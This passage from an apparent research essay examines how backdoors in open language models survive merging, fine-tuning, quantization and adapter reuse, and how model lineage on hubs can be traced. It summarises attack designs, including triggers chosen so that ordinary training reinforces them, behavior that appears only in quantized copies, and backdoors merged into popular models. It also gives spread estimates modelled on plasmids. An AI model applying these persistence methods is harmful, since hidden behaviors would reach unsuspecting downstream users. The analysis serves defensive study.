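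The saving matters because few uploads succeed. If an attacker's files did as well as the average upload, each would have a 1.5% chance of joining the repositories that account for nearly all downloads. The chance that at least one of a hundred would do so is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. This estimate is generous. Merging makes files easier to produce but does not attract users to them, and each file competes with the free original it copies, which is usually at least as good. A hundred similar uploads by one person would also tend to fail together.

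### Further training

People often train a downloaded model on their own data, which almost never contains the trigger. It might seem that such training would leave the backdoor alone. A single weight matrix W shows why it often doesn't. Let x be the internal state that enters the matrix on an ordinary training example, and let g measure how the model's error changes with each of the matrix's outputs. One training step replaces W with

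W − η · g xᵀ

where η is a small step size. If a triggered prompt produces the state t, the matrix's output for that prompt changes by

−η · (x · t) · g

If x and t did not overlap, x · t would be zero and training on ordinary examples would not change the response to the trigger. Real states do overlap, so the response changes, which may weaken or strengthen the backdoor. A general misaligned disposition acts on ordinary inputs, where the overlap is greatest. Further training should therefore affect it more than it affects a backdoor with an unusual trigger, though the experiments below tested only backdoors.

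The best-known evidence that hidden behaviors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure or insecure code depending on the year stated in the prompt. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behavior, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Later measurements on small models are more mixed.

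In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to tell positive from negative film reviews, and planted a backdoor that made them refuse to answer. They then trained the backdoored models twice more, first on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics. On Llama 3.2 1B, a plain backdoor worked 87% of the time at first, 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it worked only 46% of the time at first and disappeared in the first round. On the smallest model, it still worked 70% of the time after the first round. A backdoor that the team wrote directly into the weights, much as Mithril had edited PoisonGPT, was weaker but more durable. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it worked 53% of the time at first and 52% at the end.

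Cui and colleagues also designed a backdoor to persist. They chose its trigger so that learning the film-review task and learning the backdoor would push the model in similar directions. Ordinary training then tends to reinforce the response to the trigger (t in the formula). This backdoor worked 99–100% of the time after both rounds on all three models.

That result depends on the clean film reviews that Cui and colleagues mixed into the second round so that the models wouldn't forget the first task. When they left the reviews out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Developers who try to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore preserve its backdoor too. But with the reviews mixed in, the model that kept its backdoor scored only 41% on mathematics, while a clean model scored 59% after the same training. The smallest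 model showed no such loss.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests a backdoor, triggered by input length, that makes a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The backdoored model sorted articles almost as well as a clean one (91.55% against 91.68%), so the backdoor could not be detected from its score.

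Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on where it sits in the network. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. After fine-tuning, backdoors in the parts that fine-tuning changes most worked only 10.8% of the time, while those in more stable parts persisted. In language models, the division between attention and feed-forward matrices may matter in a similar way. Training an attention-only adapter on top of a carrier leaves the carrier's feed-forward weights unchanged, and the backdoors of Liu and colleagues depend most on those weights. The new adapter can still disturb the backdoor by changing the hidden states that reach the feed-forward weights.

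By Liu and colleagues' counts, at least 80% of the LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B modified only attention matrices. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B, about 29% did, and most of the rest modified both attention and feed-forward matrices. If that trend has continued, the typical adapter now changes more of the weights that a backdoor might depend on.

Ordinary users can't count on a brief fine-tune to remove a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues trained their merged model on 300 clean examples, and the backdoor still worked every time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes training five models on 50 examples of refusals, after each had been given a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% on Qwen3 4B Instruct, but rose by 2 to 8 percentage points on the other four models, which is no more than four answers in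 a test of 50. One of those four, a Llama 3B base model, also went from complying with 10% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger to complying with all of them. Deliberate cleaning is a separate matter.

### Quantized copies

Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size s:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

At four bits the step is large, and an adapter's change to a single weight may be much smaller than the step. But if an adapter shifts many weights by a tenth of a step each, about nine in ten round to the same value as before and one in ten moves by a whole step, so the average shift stays the same, with some added noise. A backdoor with a balance well above the threshold, such as the +4 of the unmerged carrier, should therefore survive about as well as the model's ordinary skills do. One that a merge has left close to the threshold may or may not survive. This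 argument rests only on arithmetic. Users who load a full-precision adapter on top of a quantized base model don't round the adapter's weights at all, although rounding the base model changes the states that reach them.

The 2026 measurements relevant to quantization concern a different kind of attack. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built models whose unwanted behavior appears only in the quantized copy. The method works because many different full-precision models round to the same copy. The attacker first trains the unwanted behavior into the model and calculates how far each weight could move without rounding differently. The attacker then trains the behavior out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range. When a user quantizes the model, the behavior comes back.

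Dardini and colleagues tried this attack on two models that translate from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friend with enemy in a test of invented military messages. After quantization, one of them did so in up to 85% of cases. How well the attack carried over between quantization methods depended on the model and the method, not just on the number of bits. That limits an attacker on a public hub, who can't know which method users will choose but can target the popular ones.

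These models need no trigger in the input because the compression itself turns on the behavior. The experiment doesn't measure whether an ordinary backdoor survives quantization, but it shows that the compressed copy many people run can have a hidden behavior even when tests of the original model find nothing.

### Adapters on a different base model

An adapter often can't be applied to another base model, because its matrices have to match the dimensions of the weights they modify, and those differ between most model families. Even when the dimensions match, a row that responds to the trigger in one model will respond to something arbitrary in another, because each training run that starts from random weights arranges the model's internal states differently.

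Closely related models are the exception, since a hidden behavior can survive a move between them. When Liu and colleagues moved the adapters carrying the 2024 brand-name backdoor from Llama 2 7B to its chat version, the backdoor still worked, though less often. The two models share the same original pretraining, so many of their internal directions probably still represent the same things.

An attacker who wants to reach users of several model families must therefore train a new backdoor for each. An adapter's backdoor also reaches fewer people as they move to newer base models, unless someone trains those models on the adapter's output.

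### Survival rates compared

The experiments report how often a backdoor works in one derivative, not its survival probability, which is the chance that a derivative still shows the behavior at all. A rate of 50% could mean that every merge responds to half of the triggered inputs, or that half of the merges respond to all of them. One way to estimate survival probability is to set a threshold, such as a success rate of at least 50%, and count the derivatives that reach it. Zhang and colleagues made 40 merges with established backdoors, none of which reached this threshold, and ten corresponding merges with their own backdoor, all of which did.

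Even such counts cover only the derivatives that researchers chose to make. Estimating how likely a hidden behavior is to survive on a hub would also require knowing which merge methods, weights and training data people there use.

In the table below, a dash means that none of the studies described here gives a rate. A single figure is the rate afterwards.

| Kind of derivative | Backdoor not built for this step | Backdoor built for this step | Source |
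|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of six image classifiers | 89–100% → 0–28% | 100% → 97–100% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Merge of ten image classifiers, carrier at weight 0.1 | 0.2–0.3% | 27–100% | Pawlak and colleagues |
| Merge of three language models | 100% → 0% | 100% → 92–100% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Attacker's merge of a backdoor adapter with a task adapter | – | 83–99.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Fine-tune on the same task | 46–100% → 0–70% | 100% → 100% | Cui and colleagues |
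| Fine-tune on other tasks, with some of the original data | 0–2% on two models | 99–100% | Cui and colleagues |
| Fine-tune on other tasks, without the original data | – | 67% | Cui and colleagues |
| Fine-tune on news classification | About 40% | – | *MetaBackdoor* |
| Quantized copy | – | 0% → up to 85% (appears only when quantized) | Dardini and colleagues |
| Adapter on a closely related base model | 85–92.5% → 15–60% | – | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
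| Adapter on an unrelated base model | – | – | – |

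## Which models descend from which, and can descent be traced?

A behavior that survives merging and retraining still spreads only if people build on the model or adapter that carries it. Most of what is known about which models descend from which comes from labels that uploaders attach to their own files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these labels to construct family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face.

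### Family trees from metadata

A tag on a model's page can name the model's parent and classify the model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link each named parent to its children. One of the resulting trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite has 18 direct derivatives: 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes. The other 128 models in the tree all descend from two of those fine-tunes. A hidden behavior in either one could have reached many models whose authors thought of them simply as Granite.

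About one in ten models on the whole hub, 191,072 in all, had a recorded fine-tuning link to a parent. Laufer and colleagues also counted 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tune in these trees has only one parent, so every chain of three ends in a different fine-tune, and subtracting the counts shows how many generations down the fine-tunes are.

| Recorded position | Fine-tunes | Share |
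|---|---|---|
| Made from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent | 150,150 | 78.6% |
| Made from a fine-tune | 29,957 | 15.7% |
| Three or more steps down | 10,965 | 5.7% |

These figures leave out every other kind of link, so a fine-tune of a merge appears in the top row however long the merge's history is. In the full data, some models have nearly 40 generations of ancestors.

The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveled off, probably because developers moved to newer base models. If so, a behavior tied to one base model has only a limited time to spread to many descendant models, although existing copies stay online.

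### Broadcast and chain spread

A file can gain a hundred descendants in two very different ways. In broadcast spread, a hundred people copy the same source directly. In chain spread, each person copies the previous person's copy. Real families fall somewhere in between, and Laufer and colleagues placed them with a measure called structural virality, which Sharad Goel and colleagues devised for posts on social networks. It is the average number of links between two members of a family. For n models it equals

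2(n − 1)/n in a pure broadcast, and (n + 1)/3 in a pure chain.

With 100 models, that is about 2 for the broadcast and 34 for the chain. Many families on the hub have low values, so they are mostly broadcasts, though with considerable branching. The number of siblings also suggests that broadcasts are common. Laufer and colleagues counted 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. The average fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings, but a few enormous families account for much of that average.

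In a broadcast, how far a hidden behavior spreads depends most on the position of the model that carries it. A behavior in the source has to survive only one modification to reach each direct copy. But the sources of the big broadcasts are mostly base models from well-known laboratories, which an anonymous uploader can't alter. That uploader's adapter is just another copy, and nothing passes from it to the other copies. It can harm the people who load it, but its behavior spreads further only if someone builds derivatives from it.

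Most uploads have no recorded descendants. The average fine-tune had 0.21 recorded fine-tuned children, and any estimate of how hidden behaviors spread has to account for this low rate. Laufer and colleagues found that adapters and quantized copies are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants. But there are exceptions, such as the two Granite fine-tunes, and an attacker needs only one upload like these.

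### What relatives have in common

Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related models. They counted the words in each model's metadata, gave rare words more weight, and calculated how similar the weighted counts were. As expected, related models were much more alike than random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which would not happen if each fine-tune changed at random.

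The reason is easy to see if every child makes a common change d and a random change of its own, e₁ or e₂. If the random changes have the same size |e| and are unrelated to each other and to d, the squared distances are

parent to child: |d|² + |e|²

sibling to sibling: 2|e|²

Sibling models are more similar to each other than to their parent when the changes they share are larger than the changes unique to each. On the hub, the shared changes include shorter documentation, a narrowing to English and more permissive licenses. A parent's description is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions labeled as automatically generated. A warning in the parent's description could easily be missing from the child's.

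The "genes" in this study are labels, so the results don't show whether behavior passes from parent to child. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, where they predicted a model's benchmark answers by averaging those of its recorded relatives. Among derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61 on a test of complex reasoning but only 0.18 on a test of following instructions. Some abilities evidently stay close to those of the relatives while others change a great deal. The individual figures are rough because the test set had 18 models, and none of the tests measured hidden behavior.

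The similarity analysis by Laufer and colleagues also leaves out merges, because a model with two parents doesn't fit in a tree. Merges are how a trait can cross from one branch to another, or between families whose base models have the same architecture. To measure structural virality, Laufer and colleagues kept only the first parent each merge's author listed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a similar simplification that keeps only each merge's most downloaded parent. That is sensible for counting lineages, but it systematically drops the obscure parent, where an attacker's contribution would most likely be.

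### Which derivatives people use

A family tree of models gives a model with two users the same weight as one with two million. Longpre and colleagues examined downloads instead. The share of downloads going to the most popular models and developers fell for several years, as hobbyists began publishing derivatives, then started to rise again in 2025. They also recorded how each model was made in a sample of 2,875 popular models, which account for about half of all downloads.

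| Method used to make the model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (includes LoRA) | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The percentages are shares of downloads, and the data for 2025 end in the summer. Quantized copies have gained the most by far. The repackager lmstudio-community and two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, together received over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Most of their files have no descendants, but a hidden behavior in any one account's files would still reach many people through direct downloads.

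Merges are a small share of the models in this table, but that share varies greatly between communities. Of the 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family that Tamura and colleagues took from a public leaderboard, 81 (57%) were merges. People who compete for benchmark scores merge often because it is an easy way to gain a few points. The sample of popular models would miss most of their models.

Public applications are even more concentrated than uploads. According to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), only 57,414 of about 2.56 million models (2.24%) were linked from at least one Space (a hosted web application). The top tenth of those linked models received 79.8% of the links. The share of models in use must be higher than 2.24%, since most Spaces don't list the models they run.

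### Missing and false records

Hugging Face lets uploaders leave the parent field empty and doesn't check what they enter. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of models on the hub document no parent. Some of those models have no parent, so the share with missing records is lower, but nobody knows by how much. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to add missing records by hand.

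Some records of descent are also wrong. In 2024, people discovered that Llama3-V was substantially copied from another project, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A year later, an anonymous group reported that a statistical profile of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. These disputes concerned credit and licenses, but a false record would also hide a model's descent from one with a hidden behavior.

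Even researchers' test sets probably contain errors. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) tested a new distance measure on a published benchmark of related and unrelated models. The measure did not match one pair listed as related, a 1.5-billion-weight model from NVIDIA and its supposed parent, Qwen2.5-7B. NVIDIA's description of the model names a different parent. Ritch also examined models on the hub and found several more whose stated parents may be wrong.

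### Finding the base model from the weights

*Witness Overlap* (2026) divides the tracing of descent into finding the family a model belongs to and working out which models within that family descend from which. Finding the family is easy when the weights are public, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, while two models trained from different random starting weights have almost nothing in common when compared weight by weight.

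Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool to identify a model's parent. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions, which are the same in any two models of the same shape, and compares this sample with stored samples from 37 base models. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on models with well-documented origins, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 cases. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. However, a tool that picked the wrong parent one time in five would still get all 13 cases right about 5% of the time.

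Ritch's measure also works between models of different sizes and vocabularies. It expresses each layer's effect in terms of the words their vocabularies share, then calculates an angle between the two sets of layers. The angle is 0 for identical models and close to a right angle (1.57 radians) for unrelated ones. Comparing 1,000 eight-billion-weight models costs about $30 in computing, not counting download time, so expense is not a major obstacle to checking the most popular files.

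Closely related models are harder to tell apart. On Ritch's scale, fine-tuning a small Qwen model for 100 steps moved it by 0.018, while quantizing it to four bits moved it by 0.258. Bin Adil and Aamir likewise found that their tool can't distinguish a light fine-tune from a heavily compressed copy. An adapter often changes a model as little as a light fine-tune does. Someone who inspects a quantized model can usually learn which base model it came from, but may not be able to tell whether a stranger's adapter was merged into it before it was quantized.

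Neither method can trace a trait that was passed on through training data. Ritch compared two small models that started from the same weights and were trained separately on nearly identical texts. After training, they were 1.55 apart, as far apart as unrelated models. If a model acquires a trait through subliminal learning, comparing weights will correctly identify its base model but reveal nothing about the teacher model.

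### Testing a claimed parent

Other methods ask whether one particular model is the parent of another. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed such a test for a trusted authority that settles disputes. The authority needs the weights of the suspected child, θ_C, and of the claimed parent, θ_P. It also needs the weights the parent started from, θ₀, and a set of test inputs related to the parent's training data. From the three sets of weights it constructs an artificial model,

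θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

which represents what the child lost or changed. It gives the test inputs to the parent, the child and the artificial model, and condenses each one's responses into a list of numbers. A small network, which Shang and colleagues trained on known families, combines the lists of the child and the artificial model. If the result is close enough to the parent's list, the authority accepts the claim.

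A rough calculation suggests why this works. For small changes in weights, a model's outputs f change almost in proportion, which gives

f(θ_C) + f(θ_Δ) ≈ f(θ_P) + f(θ₀)

The approximation holds if the child's weights are close to the parent's, as they are after fine-tuning. For a model with a different origin, θ_Δ is a meaningless mixture and the two sides of the approximation differ.

Shang and colleagues tested the method on language models from Hugging Face, using 27 derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and 51 of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Some of these derivatives were parents of others. In the Llama family, the method recognized 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. In the Qwen family, it recognized 99% and wrongly accepted 1%. For LoRA versions of the image model Stable Diffusion 2, it recognized all the true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones.

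These error rates are good enough for a dispute about one pair of models, but less so for searching a large collection. Suppose a carrier has 100 descendants among 10,000 models of the same architecture. At the Llama rates, the test would find 97 of them and flag 198 models that don't descend from it, so about two-thirds of the matches would be wrong.

The similarity score also falls with each generation. In families of image classifiers, it was typically 0.83–0.88 for a parent, 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39–0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models stayed below about 0.2. Shang and colleagues had no suitable grandparents among the language models and used siblings instead, so nobody knows how well the test would work on a long chain of language models.

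### Rebuilding a tree from likelihoods

Testing models in pairs doesn't produce a family tree, and some models are available only through an online service that keeps the weights private. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method requires only that the service provide the probability the model assigns to a given answer to a given question. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's examples, and the model's descendants inherit much of the increase.

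For each task, the method calculates how much the average log-likelihood changes from a possible parent f to a possible child m. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the smallest, the score for the pair is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

A true child has learned exactly one more task than its parent, so its log-likelihood should change a lot on that task and by close to zero on the others. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model P, then fine-tunes P on translation to make model C, and each step raises the log-likelihood of its own task by 0.5. From P to C, the log-likelihood should then rise by 0.5 on translation and stay about the same on mathematics.

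| Proposed parent → child | Mathematics | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model → C | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| P → C | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| C → P | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct parent-child pair has the highest score, and reversing its direction makes the score negative. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score. Ogawa and colleagues call this method TRACE-Edge. Their alternative, TRACE-Set, estimates which tasks each model has learned and looks for a parent that has learned one fewer task.

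They tested both methods on 25 trees of seven or nine models each, which they built from Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the share of models each method assigned to the right parent, using either the actual training examples or new examples of the same tasks.

| Method | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every model comes directly from the base model | 31.7% | 31.7% |
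| Link models whose answers are most similar | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |

An outsider will rarely have the training examples, so the right-hand column is more realistic, and the best method in that column is wrong almost half the time. TRACE-Edge fell to 47.5% when it also had to guess which model was the base. In the same trees, distances between the weights revealed every link, though not its direction. Likelihoods are therefore a poor substitute for weight distances on a public hub, where anyone can read the weights.

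The method also assumes that the investigator knows every task used in the family, and someone who hides a backdoor won't list it as one. The investigator might still identify the right parent from the advertised skills, but the backdoor would not show up in the scores unless the investigator happened to test for it.

The algorithm also depends on having every model in the family. If P is missing from the example, the algorithm must still assign C a parent. The base model scores 0, and so does any sibling of C trained on a third task, because C is better than the sibling at translation and worse at the third task. The algorithm would pick one of them, and its output would not show that a model was missing. Gaps are normal on real hubs because people delete models, keep them private or never upload intermediate versions. If the missing model was the original carrier, the reconstructed tree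 would lead investigators to the wrong source.

### Models with several parents

Ogawa and colleagues exclude all merges. In the example, a half-and-half merge of P with a translation model would be roughly 0.25 worse than P at mathematics and 0.25 better at translation, so P would score 0 as its parent. The base model would also score 0, so the score would not distinguish either real parent from it. Shang and colleagues included some merges among their language models but did not report accuracy for them separately.

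Weights preserve more information about descent. In Ritch's experiments, an equal merge of two Qwen models was about 0.14 from each parent, close enough to place it clearly in the same family. When the merge used DARE, which here discarded most of each model's changes, the distance to each parent grew to about 0.8, half the distance between unrelated models.

Bin Adil and Aamir can often recover the recipe of a merge. Because most merges are weighted sums, the samples that their tool takes add up in the same proportions as the full weights. If y is the sample from the merge, x₀ the one from the shared base model and xᵢ the one from parent i, then

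y − x₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

and ordinary regression gives the proportions βᵢ. Subtracting the base model is essential. Fine-tunes of one base model are more than 99% alike, and regression can't separate nearly identical ingredients, but the changes that each author made are usually quite different from one another. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

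This works only if the investigator has the right list of candidates. In one test, Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, and the regression gave a weight of 0.44 to one of its grandparents instead. An investigator who has a known malicious adapter could in principle add it to the list and check whether a suspicious merge contains it, but nobody appears to have tested this with adapters. It also can't reveal an adapter that nobody suspects, because the hub has tens of thousands of them and an unlisted one would become part of the unexplained remainder.

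### Copies outside the hub

All these methods need access to the model, or at least to its likelihoods. A company that merges a downloaded adapter into the model behind its customer-service assistant uploads nothing, so there is no tag to read or file to compare. The hub records the download, but Longpre and colleagues stress that downloads are at best a proxy for use. A download count doesn't show whether the company deployed the adapter or deleted it.

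Ogawa and colleagues' method needs log-likelihoods, but outsiders who talk to the assistant usually get only text. Shang and colleagues assume that the authority can obtain a suspect's weights through a legal complaint, but somebody must first suspect that particular company. The recorded trees therefore give only a minimum count of a carrier's descendants, and a recall based on them would miss the private copies, including those that serve the most people.

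## What does gene transfer between bacteria predict about the spread?

The recorded family trees roughly show how often people build on each other's models, and the laboratory experiments measure how often a backdoor survives when they do. Combining these rates gives a forecast of how far a hidden behavior would spread. Biologists have made similar forecasts since the 1970s for genes that pass between bacteria, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Their models explain how a harmful gene can spread by travelling with a useful one, and why some outbreaks grow while others die out. Much of the mathematics also applies to hubs, but they differ from bacteria in ways that change the forecast.

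### Plasmids and their cargo

Most of a bacterium's genes are on its chromosome, but many bacteria also contain plasmids, separate pieces of DNA that replicate on their own. When the cell divides, its daughters usually inherit copies. Some plasmids can also move to a neighboring cell through a thin tube, a process called conjugation. Conjugation is the best-studied kind of horizontal gene transfer, the passing of genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. Hernández-Beltrán, San Millán and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics*, report the common view that resistance genes spread among medically important bacteria mainly through plasmids.

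Plasmids that can transfer themselves typically also carry "cargo" genes, which have nothing to do with copying or moving the plasmid, as Koonin (2016) explains in *Horizontal gene transfer*. Resistance genes are cargo. An adapter similarly adds a function and may also contain something else. Merging it into the base model's weights corresponds to moving the plasmid's genes into the chromosome.

A plasmid usually slows its host's growth, because the cell spends energy copying extra DNA and making extra proteins. Cells can also lose a plasmid by chance. If a cell has n copies when it divides and each copy ends up in either daughter at random, the chance that one daughter gets none is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. With four copies, this happens in one division in eight, and with twenty, in about one in 500,000. Without transfer or some benefit to the host, cells that lack the plasmid would outgrow the others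 and the plasmid would disappear.

### When a costly plasmid persists

In 1977 Frank Stewart and Bruce Levin worked out when transfer can make up for these losses. Imagine a vessel of bacteria with fresh nutrients flowing in, and fluid flowing out at a rate w and taking some of the cells with it. Cells without the plasmid settle at a density N*, at which they multiply just fast enough to replace those that wash out. Cells with the plasmid multiply more slowly by a fraction c and lose the plasmid at a rate τ. Each one also passes the plasmid to other cells at a rate γN*, which is higher when there are more cells to meet. If the plasmid is rare at first, it spreads when

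γN* > cw + τ

For a plasmid to spread, transfer must outpace the combined effect of slower host growth and loss at cell division. In an example from *Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics*, the plasmid slows growth by 5%, cells wash out of the vessel at a rate w of 0.2, and the plasmid is lost at a rate τ of 0.001. Each cell must then make more than 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.011 transfers per unit of time. A cell stays in the vessel for 1/w = 5 units of time on average, so a plasmid that slows growth this little needs only about 0.055 transfers per cell during that stay.

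Laboratory cultures behave as the condition predicts. In *Persistence and reversal of plasmid-mediated antibiotic resistance*, bacteria with a costly plasmid that could not transfer disappeared within two weeks. When the plasmid could transfer, cells that had it soon dominated the culture despite the cost. Intermediate outcomes seem to be uncommon. *Mobile Compensatory Mutations Promote Plasmid Survival* reports simulations with many random combinations of costs and rates, in which plasmids were either prevalent or nearly extinct in the long run.

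### A useful gene with a harmful passenger

Now suppose the plasmid also has a useful gene, such as one for resistance to an antibiotic in the vessel, which speeds up growth by a fraction b. It may carry a harmful gene too, which slows growth by a further fraction h. The condition becomes

γN* + bw > (c + h)w + τ

A plasmid can spread without any transfer if its useful gene helps the host enough. With the earlier figures, a benefit of 10% and no transfer, the left-hand side is 0.02 and the plasmid spreads as long as h is below 4.5%. Natural selection favors the plasmid as a whole, so the harmful gene spreads even though the host would be better off with a plasmid that carried only the useful gene.

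Almost half of all plasmids cannot transfer between bacteria, according to findings cited in *Positive selection and compensatory adaptation interact to stabilize non-transmissible plasmids* (San Millan, Peña-Miller and colleagues, 2014). In the paper's own experiments with one such plasmid, the bacteria evolved so that carrying it no longer reduced their fitness. The plasmid still persisted only when antibiotics favored its resistance gene, because bacteria kept losing it by chance.

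A useful gene doesn't protect its plasmid forever, because the gene can move into the chromosome. The cell then keeps the benefit and can lose the plasmid, along with any harmful genes on it. Biologists call this the plasmid paradox because plasmids with useful genes seem to have no lasting advantage. Hernández-Beltrán and colleagues describe one proposed solution, the hitchhiking hypothesis, in which plasmids persist by repeatedly moving into strains that are succeeding for other reasons.

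Both ideas have counterparts on a hub. When a laboratory releases a base model that already has an adapter's skill, people have less reason to use the adapter, so its backdoor reaches fewer people. Merging the adapter doesn't have this effect, because it normally adds the whole correction, including the part that produces the backdoor. Hitchhiking corresponds to an attacker merging a backdoor into someone else's successful model and republishing it. The copy then competes on a skill that the attacker didn't create.

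### From cells to files

| In bacteria | On a hub | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to other cells (γN*) | Reuse by people who build on a carrier and publish the result | Published derivatives per carrier |
| Cost to the host (c and h) | Lost performance, which makes people choose another file | Score compared with a clean version |
| Loss at cell division (τ) | Dilution in merges and overwriting during further training | Survival probability |
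| A useful gene (b) | Popularity that the advertised skill brings | Reuse compared with similar files |

Popularity affects spread through reuse, so the first and last rows of the table overlap more on a hub than in bacteria. Most backdoored adapters in the earlier experiments scored within about a point of clean ones, although some merged programming adapters lost a fifth of their score or more.

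The term h also works differently on a hub. A harmful gene slows a bacterium's growth even if nothing detects the harm, but a hidden behavior reduces reuse only if people notice it. A backdoor that does serious damage to a few users can therefore have an h of almost zero. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a related problem in a mathematical model of evolving agents. An agent generates variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best one. If the evaluation has the wrong target, trying more variants only gets the agent there faster. Selection on real outcomes can correct the error, but possibly very slowly. People who make many merges and keep the one with the highest benchmark score search in much the same way, and a larger search won't remove a behavior that the benchmark never tests.

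Dilution has no close equivalent in plasmids, because a daughter cell inherits either a working copy or none. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes dilution as mixing one adapter with another of equal overall size, so an equal mix keeps half of the first one's correction. Dilution resembles blending inheritance, the theory biologists held before they understood genes. In Darwin's time, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that if offspring were an average of their parents, every cross would halve a rare new trait and it would soon vanish. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that Jenkin's objection applies to models that learn from the average of several parents' outputs.

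Averaging weights has a similar effect on a backdoor. In the linear example used earlier for merging, a backdoor of strength s overcomes a preference of m units only while its weight in the merge is above m/s. Suppose one person after another merges the latest version half and half with a clean model. After k merges the weight is (1/2)ᵏ, so the backdoor still works if

k < log₂(s/m)

With s = 6 and m = 2, the limit is about 1.6, so the backdoor survives the first merge and fails after the second. Doubling s gains the attacker exactly one more merge, so it is hard to overcome repeated averaging by strength alone. Some merge methods don't average this way. Gilestro found that merged language models did better than every parent when each parent kept its strongest contribution. People want such methods for this reason, but the methods may also preserve a strong backdoor.

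### A worked example

The size of an outbreak depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces. In this example, people make several kinds of derivative from a carrier on a hub. All the inputs are invented.

| Kind of derivative | Number per carrier | Survival probability | New carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Merge | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Quantized copy | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 |

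People go on to build on the fine-tunes and merges in the same way, but nobody builds on the quantized copies. Only the first two rows therefore keep the chain going. Each carrier leaves

R = 1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75

new carriers of its own kind, on average. The next generation has 0.75² ≈ 0.56, the one after that 0.42, and so on. The expected total, including the first carrier, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 4

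Each of these four has, on average, 3.8 quantized copies that still show the behavior, or 15.2 copies in all. The chain dies out, but the original upload is only one of 19.2 expected carriers. About four-fifths of these are quantized copies that people run at home or in products.

Epidemiologists use the same sum. Their reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the mean outbreak size as 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. The mean size rises steeply as R approaches 1, from 4 at R = 0.75 to 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95.

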